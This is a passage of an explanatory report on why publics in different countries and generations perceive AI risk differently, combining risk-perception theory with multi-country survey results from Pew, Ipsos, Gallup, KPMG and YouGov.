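# Why countries and generations differ in how risky they think AI is, and how lasting those views are

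## What AI risk perception means and why publics might differ

Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) varies between countries. Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries for its October 2025 report, *How People Around the World View AI*. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Both countries are rich democracies with large technology industries, so the reason for the gap is not obvious.

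Social scientists use "risk perception" to mean how likely and how bad a person thinks the harms of something are, as distinct from the risk itself. A public can be calm about a real danger or alarmed about a trivial one, so the two percentages are evidence about Americans and South Koreans, not about how dangerous AI is.

Public perceptions of AI risk affect politics. Safety regulation, meaning binding rules meant to prevent harm from AI (testing, limits on use, limits on development), is easier to pass and keep when voters want it and continue to want it. If Americans worry about AI because it is new and strange, their worry may fade as they get used to it, and a law that depends on that worry may lose support within a few years. If the worry comes from values people acquired when young, it could last for decades. How long publics will differ therefore depends largely on why they differ.

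### What a survey answer contains

The concern question offered three answers: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* that "equally both" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries. Pew Research Center also found no country where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited, so at least 54% of South Koreans either answered "equally both" or gave no answer. It is fair to call South Korea relaxed about AI only in the sense that few people there lean towards worry, since most are not mainly excited about it.

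Concern and excitement are also emotions, which differ from judgements of risk. One person may think AI has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster and feel little about it, while another may feel nervous without having any particular harm in mind. Because the question sets concern against excitement, a person can move from "equally" to "more concerned" by getting bored with chatbots, without any change in how dangerous they think AI is.

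Trust is distinct from perceived risk. Trust in AI is the willingness to rely on AI systems, for example by following a machine's diagnosis or riding in a driverless car. It differs from trust in the companies that make the systems and the governments that regulate them. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, used the term social trust for the willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing a technology. Pollsters can measure social trust separately from concern, and countries with similar levels of concern can differ in trust. About half of Greeks and about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, but 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, compared with only 22% of Greeks.

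Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found authors using perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. Sometimes it meant confidence that a system works, and sometimes confidence in developers or institutions. A person may also mix the two, for example by accepting an AI diagnosis because they trust the hospital.

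Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and none of the questions above measure it. A voter can tell a pollster that AI worries her and then choose a candidate based on housing costs. A politician deciding whether to spend effort on an AI bill may therefore care more about salience than about the share of people who say they are concerned.

People can have different risks in mind when they call AI risky. They may worry that it will take their jobs, flood their news with false information and forged video, or escape human control. Losing control would mean that powerful systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. A question about "AI in daily life" combines all these worries into one percentage, and probably captures more of the everyday ones. Biały and colleagues found that the largest group of studies,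 99 of the 251, dealt with AI in general, and almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Yet attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used. People tend to be more favourable when it assists a human expert, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens rights, as in surveillance.

A national figure for concern about AI is limited evidence of support for safety regulation. Someone who fears losing their job may want retraining schemes or a tax on automation, but have no view on whether laboratories should test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

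### Ages, periods and cohorts

Comparing generations means separating age, period and cohort effects. An age effect is a change in attitude that comes with growing older or reaching a stage of life, whatever the year of birth. A period effect is a change that affects all ages at about the same time, for example after a major event. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, which researchers usually trace to their experiences when young.

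Schooling is the clearest example of a difference between birth cohorts. *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, Inglehart's 1971 article on changing values, reports that 87% of Dutch people aged 16 to 24 had gone beyond primary school, against 25% of those aged 65 or over. Hardly any of the old would return to school and the young would keep their schooling as they aged, so a single survey was enough to forecast a better-educated Dutch public. Attitudes to AI are much less safe to project this way, because young people may change their opinions as they get older, and one survey cannot show whether an age gap comes from age or from cohort.

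Repeated surveys help show how lasting views of AI are, but the kind of survey matters. A repeated cross-section asks the same question of a new sample each time, so it shows change in the public but not in individuals. A panel asks the same people again and shows who changed their mind. Suppose the share of people mainly concerned about AI rises from 40% to 50%. Ten in every hundred may have become worried while everyone else kept their view, or thirty may have become worried while twenty stopped worrying. In the second case, opinions would be far less settled than the ten-point change suggests. Only a panel can distinguish the two cases. Although Pew Research Center draws its American respondents from a standing pool called the American Trends Panel, comparing the pool's percentages at two dates is still a cross-sectional comparison unless someone links each member's answers.

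### Five explanations and their predictions

The main explanations for why people differ over risk predate public concern about AI. They come from work on nuclear power, pollution or party politics, so applying them to AI extends the original arguments, in places loosely.

*Dread and unfamiliarity.* In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) describes studies in which he and his collaborators asked laypeople to rate dozens of hazards on a list of qualities. Most of the ratings could be summarized by two dimensions. The first, dread, is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the harm. The second, how unknown the hazard is, is high when it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power ranked high on both and bicycles low on both. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought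 it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated, whatever the experts' estimates of deaths per year.

Loss of control over AI, unlike an unreliable chatbot, fits almost every part of the description of a dreaded and unknown hazard. But Slovic was explaining why people fear some things more than others, and Americans and South Koreans have largely the same technology in mind when they think of AI. For his account to explain differences between countries, their publics must differ in how dreadful or how strange AI looks to them. Familiarity could produce such a difference, since a tool that people use at work every day stops being strange. But if dread counts for more than strangeness, daily use may calm people about chatbots without reducing their fear of catastrophe.

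Prediction 1 is that people worry more about AI the more catastrophic and uncontrollable they think it is, and the less familiar they are with it. Countries and age groups that use AI a lot should worry less, and worry should fall as use spreads, unless something makes AI seem more catastrophic or uncontrollable.

*Worldviews.* Slovic's account starts from the hazard, whereas *Risk and Culture* (Douglas and Wildavsky, 1983) starts from the society. Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, asked why people guard against some dangers and ignore others when nobody can attend to them all. They answered that people select the dangers that support the way of life they favour. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, divides the argument into two claims. The first is that blaming a behaviour for harm is a way to restrict it and censure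 those who engage in it, so every way of life benefits from noticing some dangers and overlooking others. The second is that individuals come to adopt whatever view of danger helps the way of life they are committed to.

Douglas sorted ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, office and the like decide who may do what. People who prize competition and self-reliance (weak group) can be expected to dismiss warnings about technology, because taking them seriously leads to restrictions on business. People attached to hierarchy (high grid) can be expected to dismiss them too, because the warnings amount to an accusation against those in charge. People who value both equality and solidarity tend to see industry as a source of injustice, so they can be expected to find the warnings easy to believe.

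AI companies are big business, so egalitarians and communitarians will probably worry about AI more than individualists will. Hierarchists are harder to predict. On Kahan's reasoning, they dismiss dangers that discredit the people at the top, rather than all dangers. They might therefore dismiss warnings about mass unemployment, which reflect badly on company bosses, but take seriously warnings about forged videos of officials, which could look like a defence of authority.

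Another version of the theory works through organisations. Douglas and Wildavsky contrasted a complacent "center" of society with an alarmed "border" of voluntary groups at its edges, and titled one chapter "America Is A Border Country". As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained the argument, a campaigning group must choose a cause that helps hold the group together. On that view, people in a country with many such groups will hear more alarms, about AI or anything else.

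Testing any of this requires measuring worldviews, which has proved awkward. The earliest scales allowed one person to score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory makes no definite prediction about what such a person will fear. Kahan instead uses two continuous scales, so each respondent has a single position on each. He and his collaborators established the scales' reliability on American samples, with items such as whether the government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Korean respondents might interpret that item quite differently.

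Prediction 2 is that, within a country, egalitarian and communitarian people worry more about AI than individualists do, even when both groups know the technology equally well. Publics should also be more worried in countries with more egalitarians and communitarians, or with more groups campaigning on those worldviews. These differences should last as long as the worldviews do.

*Trust as a shortcut.* Most people cannot inspect a reactor or a language model, but they can form an opinion of whoever is in charge of it. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 participants to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. When people knew little about a hazard, they relied on trust in place of knowledge, and their trust was strongly correlated with their judgements of its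 risks and benefits. When they knew a lot, there was no significant correlation. Participants also tended to see risky things as having few benefits. This pattern weakened once the researchers controlled for trust, as one would expect if trust influenced both judgements.

The sample was small and the evidence is correlational. People who already think a technology is dangerous may distrust the authorities for allowing it, in which case perceived danger would be reducing trust, not the other way round. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledged that researchers have often questioned how much trust matters, and argued that the type of trust people rely on in a given situation also matters. Some later versions of the model give more weight to whether people think an authority means well than to whether they think it is competent.

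For AI, it is unclear who the authority is. A South Korean might trust her government but distrust the American company whose chatbot she uses. It is also unclear what would count as knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns a lot about its mistakes, but not whether a much more powerful successor would stay under control, so trust might still shape even heavy users' views of the largest risks.

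The third prediction is that people who trust the companies and governments in charge of AI think it is less risky. This link is weaker among people who know more about AI. People in more trusting countries should therefore worry less about AI, but a scandal or a change of government could make them worry more.

*Prosperity and values.* Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, argued that people put up with the side effects of technology while they are struggling for their "daily bread". Once most of them have enough to eat and a welfare state to support them, that struggle no longer justifies the pollution, and politics turns to who should bear the hazards that industry creates. Beck thought West Germany had begun this change by the early 1970s. He attributed it partly to advanced industry producing new and larger dangers, and not only to a change in how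 people saw them. He also thought that people cannot see or smell most of these dangers and know of them only through experts and the media, which gives scientists, journalists and lawyers great influence over what the public fears. Most people seem to have heard about loss of control over AI in this way.

Inglehart had a related idea. He argued that people give priority to their most pressing unmet needs but tend to keep the priorities they formed in youth, so values change more slowly than living conditions. In 1970 he had pollsters in six West European countries ask people to choose two goals out of four, which were maintaining order, giving people more say in political decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech. Choosing order and prices indicated what he first called acquisitive and later materialist values. Choosing more say and free speech indicated what he came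 to call postmaterialist values. The materialist pair was more common than the postmaterialist pair in all six countries, from 30% against 17% in the Netherlands to 43% against 10% in West Germany. He expected the balance to tip slowly and, as Inglehart (2007) still maintained, mostly through younger generations replacing older ones.

For Beck, risk perception depends on how rich a country is now, while for Inglehart it depends on how rich the country was when a person was growing up. The two differ for older people in a country like South Korea, which went from poor to rich within one lifetime. By Inglehart's reasoning, older South Koreans, who remember scarcity, should be readier to accept a technology that promises growth, and younger ones should be more critical. His reasoning also implies that doubts will appear first in the comfortable middle class. Job loss complicates this, because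 a materialist who is anxious about the next pay cheque has a strong reason to fear AI. The prediction is clearer for harms that do not threaten people's incomes.

Prediction 4 is that publics in rich countries worry more about AI than publics in poor ones. Where prosperity is recent, people who grew up with it should worry more than their elders. These differences should change only as younger generations replace older ones.

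*Formative years.* Inglehart drew on a more general argument, that what people live through when young stays with them. The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave it its classic form in the 1920s. He compared a generation to a social class, whose members need not know each other or feel any solidarity, but whose position exposes them to certain experiences and closes off others. New people keep meeting the existing culture for the first time, and this "fresh contact" lets them see it differently from older people. People born at the same time must also live through the same history to form a generation in any useful sense, so Mannheim did not count young people in China and Germany around 1800 as one.

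Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, set out two rival hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies with age, which researchers could check against panels of American voters. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, people are highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops sharply and stays low for life. Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, it declines gradually throughout life. Other psychologists have proposed a third pattern, in which openness falls until middle age and rises again in old age. If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, the views of AI held by people now over thirty are more or less fixed, and public opinion will change mainly through births and deaths.

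AI is an odd case for this theory, however, because people of every age encountered it at about the same time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, somebody born in 2005 was 17, an age when attitudes supposedly set, while somebody born in 1955 was 67 and had no earlier opinion of chatbots to hold on to. The older person may still have had a settled attitude to technology in general, such as science optimism (the belief that science and technology make the world better), and their opinion of AI may follow from it. The theory also does not predict which generation will be more worried. People who came of age with AI might take it for granted, or they might remember it as the reason their first job was hard to find. Prediction 4, by contrast, is that the young will be more worried wherever prosperity is recent, and Prediction 1 is that they will be calmer wherever they use AI more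 than older people do.

The fifth prediction is that people who were in their late teens and early twenties when AI spread will keep the view of it they formed then, so the gap between them and older cohorts will persist as they age. Because young people in different countries first encountered AI under different conditions, the gap should differ in size, and perhaps in direction, between countries.

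## What international surveys find

Four of the five predictions are about which publics should worry more about AI, so testing them requires knowing who worries and about what. Several organisations now ask people in dozens of countries the same questions. Their surveys consistently find that Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are among the more worried publics and the Chinese among the more enthusiastic, but the findings are much less consistent for Italians, Brazilians and Indians. South Koreans are relaxed about AI in general but as pessimistic as any other public about its effect on jobs.

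### Concern weighed against excitement

In the 25-country survey described above, people weighed concern against excitement in a single answer. Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, about 1,200 in each country. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea and ten in Europe, and met them face to face in ten others, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and Israel. Both methods reach people who are not online, which matters most in the poorer countries. Australians answered through an online panel, and 5,023 Americans did so online or by phone in June.

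The table shows results for eleven of the countries, from most to least concerned, as percentages of adults. The "no answer" column is 100 minus the sum of the three answers, so it may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 47 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 | 45 |
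| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 | 44 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 41 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 51 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 53 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 | 36 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 14 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

India and South Korea have the lowest shares of adults who are mainly concerned about AI, but for different reasons. Nearly every South Korean gave an answer, and 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any of the 25 countries. In India, a quarter of adults gave no answer, and only 14% had heard a lot about AI. Among Indians who answered, 26% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited. Excluding people who gave no answer also raises the concerned share in Nigeria from 24% to 30%, about the same as in Germany. Some of the apparent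 lack of concern in India and Nigeria is therefore due to unfamiliarity with AI.

Among rich countries, awareness explains much less of the difference in concern. Americans, Germans and Japanese were about equally aware of AI, yet half of Americans were mainly concerned about it, compared with fewer than three in ten Germans and Japanese. People in wealthier countries had generally heard more about AI (the correlation between income per person and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81), but in South Korea only 21% said they had heard a lot, a smaller share than in South Africa. It is hard to know whether South Koreans had heard less or set a higher bar for "a lot".

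In 2026 Pew Research Center widened the survey to 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported growing concern in some places and included a chapter on how widespread concern is in high-income countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 37%, and the median share who were equally concerned and excited was 41%. The median for concern in 2025 was 34%, but that survey covered a different list of countries, so the three-point difference does not establish a trend.

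Israel was the only country surveyed in 2026 where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. South Korea had also leaned towards excitement in 2025, by 22% to 16%, but no longer did in 2026. In the United States, 52% of adults were mainly concerned in June 2026 and 9% mainly excited, according to *Young adults concerned about AI* by the American polling firm SSRS.

### Excitement and nervousness together

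For its 2026 AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 online in 32 countries in March and April. It asked separately whether products and services using AI made them excited and whether they made them nervous. Across the 32 countries, an average of 50% were nervous. In China 83% were excited and 40% nervous, while in Canada 26% were excited and 67% nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports figures for Britain close to Canada's, with 29% excited and 62% nervous.

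The two Chinese percentages add up to 123, so at least 23% of Chinese respondents must have felt both excited and nervous. Indians also score high on both questions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that many people feel both. The Canadian percentages add up to only 93, so the nervous majority and the excited minority could be entirely separate groups, though the totals cannot show whether they are.

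Someone who is both very excited and very nervous about AI would probably tell Pew's interviewers "equally both", as would someone who feels a little of each or hardly thinks about AI. The large middle groups in South Korea, Japan and Germany could contain any mixture of these people. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's participants tended to see risky things as having few benefits. Canada and China fit that pattern when compared with each other, but India does not, so a public can expect a great deal from AI and still be afraid of it.

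Ipsos asks about "products and services using AI", which is likely to make people think of phones and chatbots more than laboratories. On average, 54% thought such products had already changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater effect in the next few years. Excitement about products is weak evidence of how people see the dangers of more powerful systems. The averages also depend on who is surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) notes that Ipsos has changed its set of countries over time. The 2025 wave covered 30 countries and 23,216 adults.

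In September 2026, Gallup reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, despite high levels of worry among Western publics (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Five days earlier, Pew had published results from 37 countries in which excitement outweighed concern only in Israel. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions each survey asked. A person can feel positive about AI overall and still be more concerned than excited about how fast it is entering daily life.

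### Rich countries and poor ones

Prediction 4 was that publics in rich countries worry more. The best support for it comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online in late 2024 and early 2025. In advanced economies, 39% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, and optimism was in the emerging ones.

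People in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI regularly (four in five, compared with 58% in advanced economies) and to have had some training in it. Half of people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought the benefits were greater, 37% thought the risks were, and 25% saw the two as balanced. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for age and education, so the younger populations of emerging economies do not account for them. They suggest, but did not test, that AI offers people in emerging economies relatively more, which encourages them to use and trust it.

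The individual countries fit Prediction 4 less well than the two averages do. The emerging economies with the strongest and most consistent enthusiasm were China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the United Arab Emirates is richer per person than Italy or Spain. Among advanced economies, trust and acceptance were comparatively high in Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia. If prosperity as such made people critical of technology, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland should be among the most doubtful, because they are among the richest countries in the world.

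Most AI surveys also leave out the poorest countries, but the World Risk Poll includes them. The poll is a set of questions about threats to people's safety that Gallup adds to its own World Poll every two years for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology*, 2026). In the 2021 round, Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% expected it mostly to help and 28% mostly to harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* described optimism in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions.

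That is close to the reverse of what Gillespie and colleagues found. Both results could be right if optimism is highest in fast-growing middle-income countries and lower in the poorest countries and most of the richest. But the 2021 round also took place before ChatGPT, when few people anywhere had knowingly used a system like it, and attitudes in poor countries may have changed since. Gallup still surveys poor countries, so it could find out. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high* reports that the latest round covered 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025.

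### English-speaking countries, Europe and Asia

Among rich countries, the most consistent difference is that the English-speaking ones are more worried about AI. In the 2025 Pew results, concern was above the median in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and no more than 13% of people in any of them were mainly excited. In August 2025, YouGov, a British polling company, compared the same four countries with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, 25% to 28% thought the benefits of AI would outweigh the drawbacks, and 31% to 36% thought the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. In the other five, between 14% and 27% expected more drawbacks than benefits. Spaniards were the most positive, with 49% expecting more benefits than drawbacks, followed by Danes at 42%.

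It is unclear why concern about AI is higher in the four rich English-speaking countries. Language itself is an unlikely cause, since English is also an official language in Nigeria, India, Kenya and South Africa, where concern was below the median in 2025. The four countries also share news stories, much of their political culture and close contact with American technology companies. Any of these might matter, but four countries with so much in common are too few to show which ones do. They are also not independent cases, because a worry that starts in the American press can easily reach Britain or Australia.

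Most Europeans are not excited about AI, but they are not especially worried either. In 2025, 31% of Swedes, 34% of Dutch people and 35% of French people were mainly concerned, all well below the American figure, but no more than 22% in any of these countries were mainly excited. In each of the nine countries YouGov surveyed, between 33% and 40% of people had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI. Ipsos's published averages can hide this because they combine Britain with the rest of Europe, then group Europe with North America as places where people tend to be nervous.

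Survey results are least consistent in southern Europe. Pew found that half of Italians and 47% of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, about the same as Americans. But a few months later, YouGov placed Italians in its more favourable group. Pew telephoned a sample of all adults, while YouGov questioned members of its own panel, so the two polls may have reached different kinds of Italians.

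Differences in trust may explain why Italians and Greeks are more concerned about AI than northern Europeans, in line with the third prediction. Of the nine EU members in the 2025 survey, Germans and Dutch people had the most trust in the EU to regulate AI effectively. The French, Greeks, Italians and Poles had the least, and the Greeks and Italians were also the most concerned. But the French were about as distrustful as the Italians and only about as concerned as the Dutch, so distrust does not always go with worry. Outside Europe, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI, and few people in either country were mainly concerned about it. Pew Research Center found that, within countries, people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their government to regulate it. Trust may reduce worry, or people who like AI may see little that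 a government could get wrong.

People in Asia are generally optimistic about AI, but their optimism varies by country. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than people elsewhere to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and Southeast Asian countries were among the most optimistic in its 2025 wave. A year later, people in China were far more excited about AI than people in Canada. But in Japan and South Korea, most people told Pew they were equally concerned and excited.

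Indonesia is harder to classify. In the 2025 face-to-face interviews, 32% of Indonesians were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited, which is close to the median for all 25 countries and doesn't suggest unusual optimism. Brazil makes Latin America hard to classify too. Nearly half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, about as many as in Australia. But when the policy research firm Public First asked people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse, Nigeria had the highest net share of positive answers, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). Answers were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Brazilians may well expect AI to be good for the country and still be uneasy about it in their own lives.

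### Which harms worry which publics

Job loss is the harm that pollsters have compared across the most countries. In 2026 Pew Research Center asked people in all 37 countries it surveyed whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot reports medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more, 13% for little difference and 25% not sure. South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, with 76% in each country expecting fewer jobs. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the American figure at 71%, up from 64% two years earlier. Nigerians were almost evenly split, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer".

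South Korea's result seems at odds with how few people there were mainly concerned about AI in 2025. Some may have changed their minds between the surveys. Others may not be alarmed by the prospect of fewer jobs, for example because the population is ageing and employers expect a shortage of workers. Nobody has shown that South Koreans reason this way, but if they do, the headline gap with the United States might arise because the two publics feel differently about AI even though they expect much the same from it.

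In many middle-income countries, better-off and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses from AI, mostly because people with less money and education were much more likely to be unsure. Across the survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more pessimistic about jobs. This counts against the part of Prediction 1 that says familiarity makes people less worried. If people in Nigeria or the Philippines hear more about AI, some of those who are unsure may come to expect losses, and publics that now seem unworried could become more like those of rich countries. However, hearing about AI is different from using it, and a single survey cannot show how individuals' views will change.

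People worry far more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about its effect on their own. In the nine countries YouGov surveyed, 45% to 66% of people thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, with the highest shares in Britain and Australia. Only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job, and no more than 9% were very worried. Worry about future careers was again higher in the English-speaking countries (33% to 36%) than in the European ones (21% to 28%). People may be less likely to base their vote on a fear that mostly concerns other people's jobs.

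YouGov also asked whether AI had had a good or a bad effect in 17 areas of life, and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones to get a net score. In all nine countries the score was positive for healthcare and for convenience at work and at home. It was negative everywhere for news and the media, national democracy, peace and security, romance, and the effect on older people. The countries differed most on job security, which scored minus 56 in Britain, plus 6 in Italy and plus 10 in Spain. They also differed widely on creative culture, from minus 25 in Britain to plus 30 in Spain. Germans were unusually likely to think AI had improved transport and helped to fight crime.

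Italians and Spaniards had not seen much damage yet, though the most common view in both countries was still that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Britons were describing the present as well as the future. Their score is far below what the labour market alone would seem to explain, since most British workers were not worried about their own jobs. News coverage could have been one source of their impression.

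Gillespie and colleagues found more agreement across countries about AI's harms than about AI in general. In the 47 countries they surveyed, 79% of people were concerned about bad outcomes, including cyberattacks, false information, inaccurate results, and the loss of human contact, privacy, skills and jobs. Views of these risks were similar across countries. About two in five people had experienced or witnessed such harms, and 64% worried that AI-generated content and bots were manipulating elections. However, people in emerging economies reported more benefits from AI and expected more. Worried and optimistic countries may therefore differ more in how much good people think AI does than in which harms they recognise.

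Their figures also show that a single scale from optimism to worry would be misleading. Worldwide, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

Most of the questions above concern products, daily life, jobs or trust. Few multi-country polls have asked about the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers, such as people losing control of advanced systems or AI causing a catastrophe. Two polls did so in 2025 and 2026.

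YouGov asked people in its nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The share choosing robots or AI varied by only seven points between countries, compared with 21 points for the share expecting AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. People in English-speaking countries are more worried about AI in general, but most of them do not consider it a leading threat to human survival.

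But someone who gives AI a one in twenty chance of ending humanity would leave it off a top-three list if they thought three other dangers were likelier. People may also worry about losing control of AI without thinking it would kill everyone. Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people found much more concern about loss of control than the YouGov percentages suggest. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, fear of losing human control over advanced systems was among the most common worries, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many people described a situation in which AI "takes control", and more than a third ranked AI as a top concern.

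Neither poll settles how countries compare in their fear of an AI catastrophe. All of YouGov's countries are Western, and the national ranking GZERO Media reports is based on whether people think AI will make society better or worse, which covers jobs, misuse and much else. The 34-point gap between Americans and South Koreans in 2025 is in feelings about AI in daily life. Americans may well fear a loss of control more than South Koreans do, but the gap in fear of catastrophe could be just as wide or not exist.

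## Why surveys of the same countries disagree

In 2026 Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries. A year earlier, Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found none where mainly excited people were the largest group. Most of the gap comes from how the two organisations counted feelings and whom they asked, not from a change in opinion.

Gallup asked a separate yes/no question about each of several emotions, such as happy, sad and worried, then compared the share of people who felt at least one positive emotion with the share who felt at least one negative one. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) gives medians of 72% for positive emotions and 41% for negative ones, with curiosity the most common emotion. Someone who is both curious and worried about AI counts in both shares. Pew would have made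 the same person weigh concern against excitement, and few people would call themselves mainly excited because they are curious. Gallup's result also depends on which emotions it listed, since each mild, pleasant word can add people to the positive share.

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, but put these questions only to those who had heard of AI. They made up 96% of adults in Singapore but 12% in Malawi, so the positive balance in Malawi describes about one adult in eight. The choice of countries also matters. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that the results published so far leave out India, Malaysia and Australia, which was one of the most concerned countries in Pew's survey.

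Even within Gallup's survey, fewer countries are optimistic when the question is more specific. Chalfant reports only 25 countries where a majority expected AI to improve their daily lives, and only 18 where a majority expected it to be good for their country.

### India and Italy

Only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, one of the lowest figures among the countries it surveyed. But Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of its Indian respondents were nervous about AI, about the same as in Britain (62%), and nearly 80% were excited about it.

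These figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Pew's 19% covers only Indians who were more concerned than excited. Another 39% felt both equally, 16% were mainly excited and 26% gave no answer. Among those who answered, the share with at least some concern could be anywhere from 26% (if the "equally" group felt little of either) to 78% (if they all felt a good deal of both). Ipsos's 63% is well inside that range. The same calculation for excitement gives a range of 22% to 74%, and the top of that range is a little below Ipsos's figure.

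Differences between the samples probably explain the rest of the disagreement. Pew's interviewers reached many Indians who knew little about AI, while Ipsos describes its respondents as affluent online consumers. Indians who know about AI tend to have strong feelings in both directions, and many others have no opinion yet, so this evidence doesn't support calling India either relaxed or nervous.

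The same arithmetic does not reconcile the two surveys' results for Italy. Half of Italians told Pew they were mainly concerned, the same share as Americans, but Ipsos found Italians less nervous than its 32-country average of 50%. Another 37% of Italians told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, and only 1% gave no answer, so between 51% and 88% of those with an opinion should have had some concern. Ipsos's figure is below that range.

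One possible reason is that Ipsos questioned people aged 16 to 74 online rather than a sample of all adults. This could also explain YouGov's more favourable Italian result. In Greece, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of people who were online several times a day or less were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. A Greek sample split evenly between the two groups would have put concern at 36%, instead of the 47% Pew reported. Pollsters adjust their samples for age, which would remove some of this error because constant internet users tend to be young. If Italy resembles Greece, an online sample would understate Italian concern even after that adjustment.

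The other possible reason is the wording. Pew asked about "the increased use" of AI in daily life, while Ipsos asked about products and services that use it. An Italian might be comfortable with a translation app but uneasy about how quickly AI is spreading.

### Wording and the middle answer

The effect of wording is easiest to see within one country, where culture and language stay the same. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five recent American surveys, all of which recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but the margin varied widely.

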